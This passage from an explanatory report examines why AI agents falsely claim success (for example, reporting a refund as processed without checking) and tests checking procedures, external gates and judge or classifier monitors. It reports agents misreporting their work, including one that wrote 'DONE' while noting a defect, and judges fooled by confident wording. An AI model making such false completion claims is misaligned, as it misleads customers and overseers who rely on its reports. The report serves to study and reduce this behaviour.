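The table applies this rule with invented numbers to a read that costs $0.03.

| Case | p | d | L | p × d × L | Is the read worth $0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 5% | 90% | $40 | $1.80 | Yes |
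| Payment system that almost never drops a request | 0.05% | 90% | $40 | $0.018 | No |
| Status page that shows "refund requested" whatever happened | 5% | 0% | $40 | $0 | No |
| Agent that loses nothing by a false report | 5% | 90% | $0 | $0 | No |

With d at 90% and L at $40, the read pays for itself if more than about one acknowledged refund in 1,200 is missing.

Three cents is a realistic order of magnitude for c, the cost of a read. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a run as the price of the text the model processes plus the price of its tool calls. A read adds to both. In the patient-advocacy runs of Vasudevan and colleagues, dividing the cost of a case by its number of steps gives about 8 cents per step for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. These averages include steps that need much more reasoning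 than a read does. Even at 8 cents, the read in the example pays for itself if about one refund in 450 is missing.

The last row of the table, where L is zero, matters most for this explanation. The left side of the rule is then zero however unreliable the payment system is, so the agent has no reason to do the confirming read if it has any downside. The customer still stands to lose $40, but the agent's L is the penalty its training gave for an unnoticed failure, which is zero if the grader looks only at the report.

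An agent with an L of zero will skip a read whether it costs a hundredth of a cent or a dollar, so skipped reads are weak evidence of cost pressure. To show that cost matters, a researcher has to vary the cost, hold everything else fixed and count the reads.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. A payment record that updates late may show no refund after the refund has gone through. If this happens in 2% of successful refunds and the agent pays the $686 again, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × $686, or about $13 per refund, far more than the $1.80 that checking saves. Waiting and reading again before repeating the payment avoids most of this loss.

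### Limits stated during a run

When an agent is close to its step limit, a confirming read uses up a step that unfinished work may need. Earlier in the run, the read has little downside beyond its price. If stated limits lead agents to skip reads, unchecked claims should be most common in runs that ended close to the limit.

BABA-Bench allows each agent 150 actions, and the prompt shows how many remain. Asking a clinic or supplier for information uses one action. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent closed the case with required work still open. Only 219 reached the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions per case on average, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Running out of actions cannot explain why those runs stopped, although seeing the count might make an agent use fewer actions long before it reaches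 the limit. Running the benchmark without a limit would test that.

Agents might also stop early because they prefer short runs, regardless of how many actions they have left. Another of the benchmark's experiments counts against this for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. The researchers gave both models a verified route, a list of steps known to complete the case, including the necessary waits. Gemini then reached every required outcome in 137 of 141 runs, up from 54, and Muse Spark in 138, up from 74. Both models usually carried out the work when they had the steps, but the experiment does not rule out a reluctance to search for steps, because the route spared them that effort.

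Agents also didn't usually save steps by breaking the rules of a case, such as by sharing a patient's details without consent. Among runs that reached every outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that broke none. This could be because difficult cases need more steps and offer more chances to break a rule. But in 75 pairs of runs by the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average, and it was shorter in only a third of the pairs.

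Search agents also leave much of their allowance unused. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive web searching. Raising the limit on each tool from 30 calls to 100 increased the number of searches per question only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

The researchers then added a running display of how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the agent opened 1.09 web pages per question instead of 0.60, and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. This suggests that a visible limit doesn't simply make agents do less, though the display came with advice on how to use the calls, which may have caused part of the change. The study measured correct answers, so it shows how a 2025 model searched under a limit but not whether such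 a model would confirm a refund.

### Runs that end without a claim

Strict limits can distort the count of false claims in another way. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot by writing programs or calling its functions directly. Looking at the scene and moving an arm both counted towards the limit on calls. Nine combinations of model and software each made 75 attempts, three at each of 25 tasks. An agent ended an attempt by calling a function and stating whether it had succeeded at the task.

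Claude Sonnet 5 made no final claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended because it reached a limit. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts (70%) ended without a claim. An agent that runs out of steps cannot make a false final claim, so a tight limit can make it look more honest than it is.

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how large this distortion can be. It falsely claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34%) with the benchmark's own software and in 11 of 41 (27%) with Claude Code. But more of the failed Claude Code attempts ended at a limit before Opus 5 made a claim. Among only the failed attempts in which it made a claim, the rate was 48% with both the benchmark's software (13 of 27) and Claude Code (11 of 23).

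Across all nine combinations, the agents claimed success in 74 (51%) of the 146 failed attempts that ended with a claim. This percentage is a better measure of how they report failure than the 15% of all failed attempts in which they overclaimed. But it covers only the attempts that ended before reaching a limit, and those may differ from the rest.

Lyu and colleagues gave every combination the same limits on a given task, so their results cannot show whether agents allowed more calls would have checked again before claiming success.

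### Penalties for calls during training

An agent can also learn to prefer short runs in training, and the preference may persist when it later has plenty of steps and no instruction to hurry. Developers do penalise extra calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use tools over several steps, subtracts this amount from the reward:

penalty = α × max(0, calls − B) / B

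α sets the strength of the penalty, and B is the number of calls allowed before it applies. For a task with a four-call reference solution, B is 6, so the agent can make two extra calls without penalty. Each call after that adds α/6 to the penalty. If the reference solution contains no confirming reads, an agent that checks after each of its four actions makes eight calls and receives a penalty of α/3.

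The slack matters because an allowance of exactly four calls would impose a penalty of α/4 on even the first confirming read. *Synthesize and Reward* similarly includes slack because complex tasks can need calls that only gather information. It still penalizes excess calls because its reward for covering the reference solution's steps would otherwise encourage agents to make too many.

Training examples could also teach agents to avoid checking. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a program labels a call unnecessary if replaying the run without it reaches the same final state and causes no new errors. These calls then serve as examples of inefficiency.

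Confirming reads would fail this test unless the program exempts them. Suppose an agent requests a refund, reads the payment record, finds no refund and sends a second request, which works. If the program deletes the read and replays the remaining calls, both requests still go out and the refund still arrives. The read looks unnecessary, even though it was the agent's reason for sending the second request. A read that supplies a value for a later call, such as a booking number, would pass because removing it would cause an error.

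In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, raters split exactly evenly between runs with fewer tool calls and runs with more when nothing else differed. They cared more about the number of conversation turns, and the scoring formula fitted to their choices penalises an extra turn about twice as much as an extra tool call. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, while others checked whether a plan was feasible or kept the agent within the user's constraints. A reward that penalises every extra call equally therefore penalises some calls that the raters did not mind.

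It is less clear how much damage such a penalty does. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. But *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against evidence such as charts, found that rewarding economical tool use cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by four to five percentage points on two test sets.

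A penalty on tool calls may discourage confirming reads more than it discourages the calls in *ToolSciVer*. Skipping one of those calls can lead to a wrong answer, which lowers the accuracy score. But when a refund has gone through, skipping the read doesn't affect a grade based on the final state, so in most training runs the read would only add to the penalty. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, then compare how often each version confirms its results and how often it falsely claims success.

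### Lower reasoning settings

Users can also cut costs by choosing a lower reasoning setting, which makes a model write less reasoning before it acts. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, keeping the cases, tools and instructions the same. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Model and setting | Runs that reached every outcome, of 141 | Of those, runs that broke a rule |
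|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 54 | 12 (22%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2, high | 74 | 12 (16%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2, minimal | 62 | 38 (61%) |

With less reasoning, Muse Spark reached the required outcomes almost as often but was much more likely to break a rule. The rules require the agent to get permission before protected actions and to confirm facts with a proper source before using them. An agent can skip these steps and still reach the right final state, just as it can skip the confirming read after a successful refund.

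Of the experiments considered here, this one most strongly supports the idea that agents omit checks in cheaper runs, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not report false completion claims at the lower settings, and most permission failures in the main runs concerned patient consent. The experiment also can't distinguish saving effort from lack of ability, because a model that reasons less may fail to notice that a step needs permission or confirmation.

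### Cheaper robot runs with fewer false claims

The robot study by Bai and colleagues seems at first to show that a cheaper way of working made Claude Code less honest. The study compared three ways of commanding the arm, with 90 episodes for each. Claude Code could send one action per reply, send a sequence of actions and see the results only at the end, or write a program that could look at the scene and adjust as it ran. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

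| Form of command | Mean cost per episode | Failed episodes | Failures claimed as successes | False claims as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | $1.58 | 38 | 27 (71.1%) | 30.0% |
| Action sequences | $0.86 | 31 | 24 (77.4%) | 26.7% |
| Programs | $0.79 | 22 | 19 (86.4%) | 21.1% |

Moving Claude Code from single actions to programs halved the cost and raised the share of failures it claimed as successes from 71.1% to 86.4%. But it also failed less often, in 24.4% of robot episodes rather than 42.2%, so false claims of success fell from 30% of all episodes to 21%.

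Even the 15-point rise is uncertain, because it is based on only 38 failures with single actions and 22 with programs. Claude Code falsely claimed success in 19 of the 22 program failures. If it had admitted failure in three of those 19, the share would have been 73%, almost the same as with single actions.

Turn limits could also explain part of the rise, since an episode that runs out of turns ends without a claim. Programs cut the median number of turns from 29 to 14, so fewer episodes may have reached the limit. Some of the 11 unclaimed failures with single actions may have been runs that ended at a limit, as in CodeActionBench, rather than admissions of failure. A breakdown of how those episodes ended would show which.

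Claude Code could also keep checking the scene while using the cheaper form of command. Across the whole study, 54% of its programs observed the scene after acting. The savings came mainly from needing fewer replies from the model. The cost of another look also cannot explain the false claims the agent made when the last images it had received already showed the failure.

Programs had a clearer drawback on a physical robot, where grasps slip and two cameras can disagree about an object's position by up to 1.5 cm. On five tasks that the researchers ran both in simulation and on the real arm, Claude Code's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 36% on the arm with programs, and from 67% to 42% with single actions. In one episode on the real arm, a program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and Claude Code wrongly declared the task complete.

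Under the decision rule, an agent should check more often on the real arm, because the chance that an action did not have its intended effect (p) is higher there. The domino program did not check more often. But it is only one example, and the researchers did not compare the rates of false claims in simulation and on the real robot.

### Easy and hard tasks

If agents claimed success to save calls, they should make fewer calls before a false claim of success than before an honest report of failure. Advani found this pattern in AppWorld only on easy tasks, where agents made 23 calls on average before falsely filing "success" and 37 before honestly filing "fail". On hard tasks, agents made 51 calls before a false success and 34 before an honest failure, so the agents behind these longer false runs had not given up early to save effort.

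False claims also made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks. Among failed runs with a filed status, agents filed "success" in 88.2% at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. Agents may be saving calls, or easy tasks may give them less reason to expect failure. In the second case, the agent acts as if p in the rule were low, which makes checking less valuable even if a read costs the same. Like the other AppWorld figures, these may not hold for current agents.

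The differences between apps also have more than one explanation. Agents reported success in 94.5% of such failures on Spotify tasks, 91.9% on tasks for the note-taking app SimpleNote, and 65.2% on Amazon tasks. A false report about an order or payment usually does more harm than one about a playlist, so agents that weighed that harm would be more careful with Amazon. Advani suggests instead that Amazon tasks require concrete changes, such as placing an order, which makes a failure harder to hide. The Spotify and SimpleNote tasks mostly involve reading.

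Saving calls can explain why an agent skips the confirming read, but not why it then reports success. In AppWorld, filing "fail" ends the run just as quickly as filing "success". An airline agent that hasn't read the payment record can still write "I have sent a request for a refund of $686", which is true and takes no more steps than writing "your refund has been processed".

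## What makes an agent check before it reports?

Some agents don't check the result of their action, and others have evidence of failure but claim success anyway. A checking procedure therefore has to make the agent look at the result and limit what it may report afterwards.

### A checking procedure

The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately.

1. Before acting, write down the postcondition and read the current state.
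2. Act.
3. Read the authoritative state, which is the record that the action should have changed. An acknowledgement is no substitute.
4. Record whether the postcondition is true, false or unknown.
5. If it is unknown, wait and read again, up to a fixed number of times.
6. If it is false, repeat the action only where a repetition can do no harm.
7. Claim no more than the last recorded answer supports.

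Writing the postcondition before acting matters because an agent that decides afterwards what counts as success can choose something it has already done, such as changing the search page's default. Reading the state before acting lets the agent tell a new refund from an old one.

The three possible answers come from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026). The paper describes a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools, that checks the state when a tool's reply is unclear. One of the answers has to be "unknown" because many systems update their records late.

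The postcondition also has to cover the whole effect. For an invoice, the wrapper checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. If it checked only that the row exists, it would accept a half-written one. Software can't work out these conditions from the tool call, so somebody has to write them for each kind of action.

### The refund with an "unknown" result

Suppose the payment system usually updates its records within a minute. The agent opens the payment record, finds a $40 refund from last month, and writes its postcondition: "The record shows exactly one refund of $686 to the card that paid for this booking." It then sends the request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The connection times out before a reply arrives.

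When a refund request times out, either the refund went through and the reply got lost, or the refund never happened. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so more reasoning cannot resolve the uncertainty, as Wang (2026) explains in *Callability Is Not Operability*. The agent should send another request only if the refund never happened. It can find out with a confirming read, or use an idempotency key, which makes it safe to send the request again in either case.

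The agent now reads the payment record. What it does next depends on what it finds.

| What the agent finds | Answer | Next step | What it may write if it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $686 to the right card | True | Report it | "Your booking shows a refund of $686 to the card you paid with." |
| A note that the system rejected the request | False | Fix the cause and send a new request | "The payment system rejected the refund, so you have not received it." |
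| A refund of $68.60 | False | Ask a person to correct the amount | "The record shows a refund of $68.60 instead of $686." |
| No new refund after ten seconds | Unknown | Wait and read again | "I have requested the refund but cannot see it on your booking yet." |
| An error instead of the record | Unknown | Wait and read again | "I have requested the refund but could not check whether it went through." |

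Some invented numbers show why a missing refund counts as "unknown" at first. Suppose that 95% of requests succeed, and that 20% of successful refunds are still invisible after ten seconds but only 1% after a minute. If the agent sees no refund after ten seconds, the chance that it is really missing is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 21%

After a minute, the chance is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%

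An agent that retried after ten seconds without an idempotency key would pay twice in about four out of five such cases, and if it waited a minute, it would still pay twice in about one in six. If the payment system doesn't support these keys, the agent should hand the case to a person instead of retrying.

The agent should stop reading once another read is unlikely to be worthwhile. If it still doesn't know the answer by then, it should say so and give the time of its last read, so that the customer knows to look again.

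### Verified tool calls

The wrapper built by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues automates part of this procedure. If a tool clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that result on. If the reply is ambiguous, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and checks the postcondition. If the postcondition is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the action with the same idempotency key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again until it reaches its limit, then reports failure.

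The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, late updates, partial changes and conflicts at three frequencies. At the highest, an action had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent sent it.

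They compared the wrapper with an agent told to retry immediately after an error, and ran each method 25 times at each fault level of each task.

| Task | Faults | Completed, retrying at once | Completed, with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, retrying at once | Runs with duplicates, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
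| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row, but with only 25 runs per method, two of the reductions, both on the customer task, narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622). The paper's summary still calls the reduction significant in all settings. The comparison also favours the wrapper because the researchers told the other agent not to check the state or use idempotency keys. Without those instructions, that agent might have done better.

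Most of the benefit came from checking. In a separate test on the customer task, the agent that retried immediately completed about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. A version that checked but never retried completed 80%, with duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper, which could also retry, did slightly worse, completing 72%, with duplicates in 28%.

The study did not measure what the agents told users, and the wrapper would let some false claims through. The wrapper accepts a clear report of success as true, so it would miss a refund that the payment system acknowledged and later dropped from its queue. It also never passes "unknown" on to the model. If the refund still doesn't appear at the last check, the model receives only a report that the call failed, and may tell the customer that there is no refund when there is one. Passing on "unknown" would let the agent report that the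 outcome is uncertain.

### When the tool's reply is wrong

Wang did measure agents' claims, in experiments that kept the task, model and fault the same and changed only the interface between the agent and its tools. In the verification tests, the tool could report success when the change had not happened, or failure when it had. Only one of the two interfaces gave the agent evidence of the actual state.

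Verification lowered the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5), a net reduction of 40 claims. The rate fell by 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model already reported cautiously without the verification evidence. The run records show that GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it.

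Even when an agent is cautious about what it claims, checking the result may still help the customer. "I cannot confirm the refund" is a correct report, but it leaves the customer to find out whether it went through. Counting incorrect claims does not show whether checking let GPT-5.6 Sol give a definite answer more often.

Verification helped more when an action had several parts and only some of them had taken effect. In these cases, it raised the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points, although this result comes from only 27 pairs.

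Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so these figures measure how much verification helps when a reply is misleading, not how often replies are misleading. The experiment also compared agents that could obtain evidence with agents that could not, so it doesn't show how often an agent will look for evidence when looking is optional.

### Requiring a measurement before a claim

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested whether optional evidence is enough. Agents wrote code to build mechanical parts in computer-aided design software from written specifications. The 13 tasks included making a flange with a ring of bolt holes, a stepped shaft and an L-shaped bracket, as well as changing existing designs. The software can measure a part's shape exactly, so a program could check each requirement within a set tolerance.

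Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted every task three times under each set of rules, giving 156 attempts per set. At first, each agent wrote the code once, without feedback, and could say "DONE". Agents could then revise their code and received measurements of each version, such as the position and depth of every hole. The measurements did not include the targets or a verdict on whether the part was correct. Under the strictest rule, the software did not accept "DONE" until the agent had seen measurements of its final version.

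| Rule | Correct parts | Completion claims that were correct | Silent failures, of 156 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 64.1% | 22 |
| Measurements, but the agent may claim completion without them | 64.1% | 67.6% | 14 |
| Measurements required before a claim | 77.6% | 96.0% | 5 |

A silent failure here is a valid solid shape that the agent called done although it failed at least one check. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the rule, because the feedback was the same. Making the measurements available barely improved the accuracy of the agent's claims, but requiring the agent to see them before reporting improved it greatly. The difference in correct claims is far too large to be due to chance, though the difference in silent failures could be (p = 0.056). Two of the four models ran under the looser rule three months later than under the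 strict one, and one of these also ran through a different service, which may explain some of the gap.

The count of silent failures excludes completion claims about code that produced no valid shape. Those claims are also false, although the failure is obvious once somebody opens the part. The published figures imply that, with these included, false completion claims fell from 55 of 56 failures with a single attempt to 5 of 35 failures under the strict rule.

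Under the strict rule, the share of attempts that ended in a claim fell from 98% to 80.8%. Agents still claimed all 121 parts they built correctly, so the drop did not come from withholding true claims. They made no accepted claim in 30 failed attempts, though in some of these they may have run out of steps.

The rule does not make an agent act on the measurements. One DeepSeek agent built a bushing, a type of sleeve, whose bore should have run the full 30 mm but stopped at 15 mm. The software reported the depth, and the agent noted in its final reply that the bore was half the required length. It still wrote "DONE", with a confidence of 0.60. To prevent this, the software itself would have to compare the measurements with the specification, or make the agent record an answer for each requirement.

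The checks also used more tokens (words or parts of words). The average attempt with checks used 2,821 tokens of input, compared with 211 for a single attempt, and about twice as much output.

Rodrigues and colleagues used thirteen tasks, which are too few to predict rates for other work. Two of the tasks account for 19 of the 31 silent failures in the main experiments. One of these, the L-shaped bracket, has a specification that engineers can read in two ways. With that task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 in 144 attempts, so the ambiguity does not explain the result. The main experiments included no OpenAI or Google model, and the only expert who reviewed the program's verdicts was a co-author.

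### Why checked steps do not make a checked task

In the design study, the agent measured the finished part. Bai and colleagues found with their robot arms that checking each action along the way is a weaker safeguard. They added automatic checks on whether the arm had grasped an object and whether it had put the object in the right place. In one version, the software reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also tried to correct them.

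| Version | Success | Failures claimed as successes | Failed episodes, of 60 | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.3% | 87.5% | 16 | 14 |
| Failed actions reported | 73.3% | 81.2% | 16 | 13 |
| Failed actions reported and corrected | 66.7% | 75.0% | 20 | 15 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show that the checks hardly changed the number of false claims. The share of failures claimed as successes fell with corrections only because there were more failures. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. With 60 episodes per version, the differences in success may be due to chance, but the checks didn't produce a large improvement.

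The checks agreed with human judgements on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. But even perfect checks on single actions could miss a failed task.

An effect can disappear after the agent has checked it. Suppose the arm stands a domino upright, the check passes, and the arm then knocks the domino over while placing the next one. Every check was correct at the time, but the chain is broken at the end. The web agent that logged in and then clicked "Logout" also undid its own work.

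An agent's steps may also all succeed without achieving the goal. Four dominoes can all stand upright in roughly the right places but too far apart for one to topple the next, and checking each domino separately would not reveal the problem. Similarly, an airline agent can check that a flight change went through but never add the extra bag the customer also asked for.

The more steps a task has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong despite passing its check. If each of ten steps has an independent 2% chance of this, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

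An agent therefore needs a postcondition for the whole task as well as for each action, and it has to check the one for the whole task after its last action. For the dominoes, that means inspecting the finished chain to see whether it would carry the motion to the bell. Checking each step is still useful because it can reveal a problem while it is easy to fix.

### Checks before an action takes effect

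Software can also check an action before it runs. This cannot confirm the effect, but it can stop some actions that would fail or change the wrong thing. Althoubi tested such checks on shell commands and code edits.

For commands, a program checks whether the syntax is valid, whether the tool exists on the computer, and whether the tool accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The false alarms all came from the check on options, because a tool's help text does not always list every option. When the program skipped one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many errors. The checks on syntax and the tool's existence caught half the errors with no false alarms, so Althoubi suggests that these two checks should block a command, while a suspicious option should only trigger a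 warning.

To make an edit, the program looks for the code the agent wants to replace. It applies the edit if it finds exactly one match, ignoring differences in spacing if necessary. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if that match is very close and clearly better than the next best candidate. In one of 8,320 trials, the program changed the wrong place without reporting an error.

However, the program also rejects many good edits. When the file had changed slightly since the agent read it, the program applied only 51% of single edits, while a more permissive method applied 98%. After a rejection, the agent has to try again, which is usually better than corrupting the file. If tests or a reviewer would catch a misplaced edit, the permissive method may be the better choice.

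These checks are fast (a median of 2.55 milliseconds for a command) and don't require calling a model. For a refund, software could confirm that the booking exists and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. But a valid request for $686 can go to the wrong passenger or get lost after the agent sends it, so the agent still needs to read the payment record afterwards.

Althoubi created the errors artificially, so they may differ from those agents make. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits, all of them valid.

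### Leaving the decision to a test the agent cannot alter

Something other than the agent can decide whether a task is complete. In the telecom tasks where false success was rare, the customer could look at the device and contradict the agent. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a similar role to a program called a gate. The gate inspects the result of each attempt, and the task counts as done only if the result passes. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

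The agent cannot influence the gate's decision through its report, because the gate never reads the agent's account of its work. Nor can the agent change the gate's code or reference data. By contrast, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the documentation of an agent framework that DeepSeek released in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

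The gate returns "pass", "reject" or "incapacity". It may return "incapacity" only when the gate itself cannot work, for instance because its reference data is missing. If the agent's output is missing, the gate must return "reject". This rule makes sense for a file the agent had to write, but it would be risky for a refund in a system that updates late. The gate would reject a refund that was not visible yet, and the agent might then send a second one. A gate for refunds also needs an "unknown" result.

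The main drawback is that users now depend on the gate, which is easy to get wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested gates from their own published collection by deliberately damaging the work and checking whether the gates detected the damage. They found 47 gates that could pass anything, all in code that had already been reviewed. Some accepted work because what they should have checked was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting it. One gate, written to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations in the formats of its own reference list, so it never examined invented citations from unfamiliar sources.

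After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. But the same defects had guided the repairs, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of work with a new kind of damage. If each bad attempt had an independent 23.3% chance of being accepted, an agent that made three bad attempts would get at least one accepted 55% of the time (1 − 0.767³). The study did not compare the system with other agent frameworks, so its effect on false completion claims is still unmeasured.

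The design study also tested a weaker form of separation. Rodrigues and colleagues had one copy of the model plan the part, another write the code, and a third look at the measurements and decide whether the part was done. There were 4 silent failures in 156 attempts, about the same as the 5 under the rule that agents must see measurements first. But the checker withheld approval from 11 correct parts, and only 61.5% of the parts were correct, compared with 77.6% under that rule. A separate checker therefore had no clear advantage over an agent that had to look at its own measurements.

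Even with a reliable gate, an agent that writes its own message to the customer can say "your refund has been processed" after the gate has rejected the work. Developers can prevent this by having the software fill in the sentence about completion from the gate's result and letting the agent write only the rest.

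## Can a monitor catch a false completion claim afterwards?

Some false claims will reach the user whatever the agent does before it reports, so a company may also want to check finished runs. The usual monitor is a second language model, called a judge, which reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task. A judge is easy to set up because it doesn't need access to the payment system or a written postcondition.

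### Five judges on customer-service runs

Advani tested five judges on about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a failure score. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for probes, is here the chance that a false success gets a higher failure score than a true one (0.5 for guessing).

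| Judge | Whole trajectory | Last message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

All the judges were poor monitors, and none reached 0.65. A checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn didn't help much. With only about 200 runs, each value could be off by roughly 0.08, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the judges.

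The last column is the most surprising. The specification lists the actions the benchmark expected, and the trajectory lists the calls the agent made, so comparing them should expose a missing refund. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it.

That is probably right for many runs, but the low scores may have other causes. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when preparing trajectories for another part of the study, and if the judges read the same shortened text, some of the evidence was missing. The published prompts also don't include the airline's rules, so a judge that saw an agent pay a forbidden refund at the customer's request could reasonably call the task complete, while the benchmark counted it as a failure.

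Advani's explanation is that judges take confident wording as proof. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure or handed over. Part of that gap is sensible, because an agent that writes "I cannot" has usually not done the task. Confident wording also can't be the only problem, because the best AUROC was still only 0.605 with all the agent's messages removed.

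### The AppWorld comparison

In AppWorld, agents file a status instead of writing a closing message, so Advani showed three judges only the sequence of calls and, in some cases, the task. The best AUROC was 0.537. Advani suggests that the judges took long, complicated sequences as evidence of completion. When Advani told the judges that a run with only GET calls cannot complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.368 to 0.274.

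These numbers are weak evidence about whether the judges could detect false claims. The AppWorld test compared false successes with honest failures, so the agent had failed in every run. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored about 0.5. A judge could also score below 0.5 without being fooled, if it rejected every run but was more confident about the honest failures.

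Advani also trained a classifier, a small program that learns from labelled examples, on the AppWorld call sequences. It scored 0.95, but the data again included only failed runs, so the label depended entirely on whether the agent filed "success" or "fail". The classifier was therefore predicting a status that a monitor could read directly. Its score shows that agents behave differently before the two kinds of report. For example, those that filed "fail" more often repeated an order. With no successful runs in the data, the score doesn't show that call sequences can separate false claims from true ones.

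### Classifiers that count words

The tau2-bench classifiers separated false successes from true ones. The simplest counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learns which ones go with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.849 on tasks absent from its training data. A version using decision trees reached 0.825, and a neural network with 184 million parameters reached 0.827, so the larger model brought no benefit.

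The decision-tree version scored 0.940 when Advani split the runs at random. The collection contains many runs of each task, so a random split puts the same tasks in the training and test data. A classifier can then learn which tasks agents tend to fail. The lower figures better indicate how the classifier would handle new requests.

These classifiers, whose most useful features include "has been", "successfully" and "I cannot", do not verify anything. The way Advani built the collection may also help them, because a failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained a confident phrase, while a successful run counted whatever its wording. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, which lowered the random-split AUROC by only 0.001, but many related words remained.

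A classifier could also use the mix of domains as a shortcut. Telecom runs made up 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that could only recognise telecom runs would score about 0.71 on a test set with that mix.

The fairest comparison is on the runs that the judges read, where the classifier scored 0.834 and the best judge 0.640. Advani balanced these runs across domains, although only 15 telecom false successes were available. Advani does not say whether the classifier had trained on any of the same tasks, which would inflate its score.

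### What flagging one run in ten finds

A company with limited staff might have people review only the runs that a monitor ranks as most suspicious. According to Advani, flagging the top 10% with the decision-tree classifier catches 72% of the false claims, and half of the flagged runs are false alarms. If the agent either did the task or falsely claimed to in each of 1,000 runs, and about 70 of the claims were false, reviewers would open 100 runs, find about 50 false claims and miss about 20. If they opened 200, they would find about 62.

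Advani reports that the best judge catches only 13% at the same 10% flag rate, and concludes that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false claims. The two percentages come from test sets with very different shares of false claims, though. That share follows from the published figures:

share of false claims = flag rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged runs that are false claims, and recall is the share of false claims that the monitor flags. Multiplying the share of runs flagged by precision, then dividing by recall, gives the share of all runs that are false claims. For the classifier, this is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, which is close to the share in the judges' test set, where 95 of 200 claimed successes were false.

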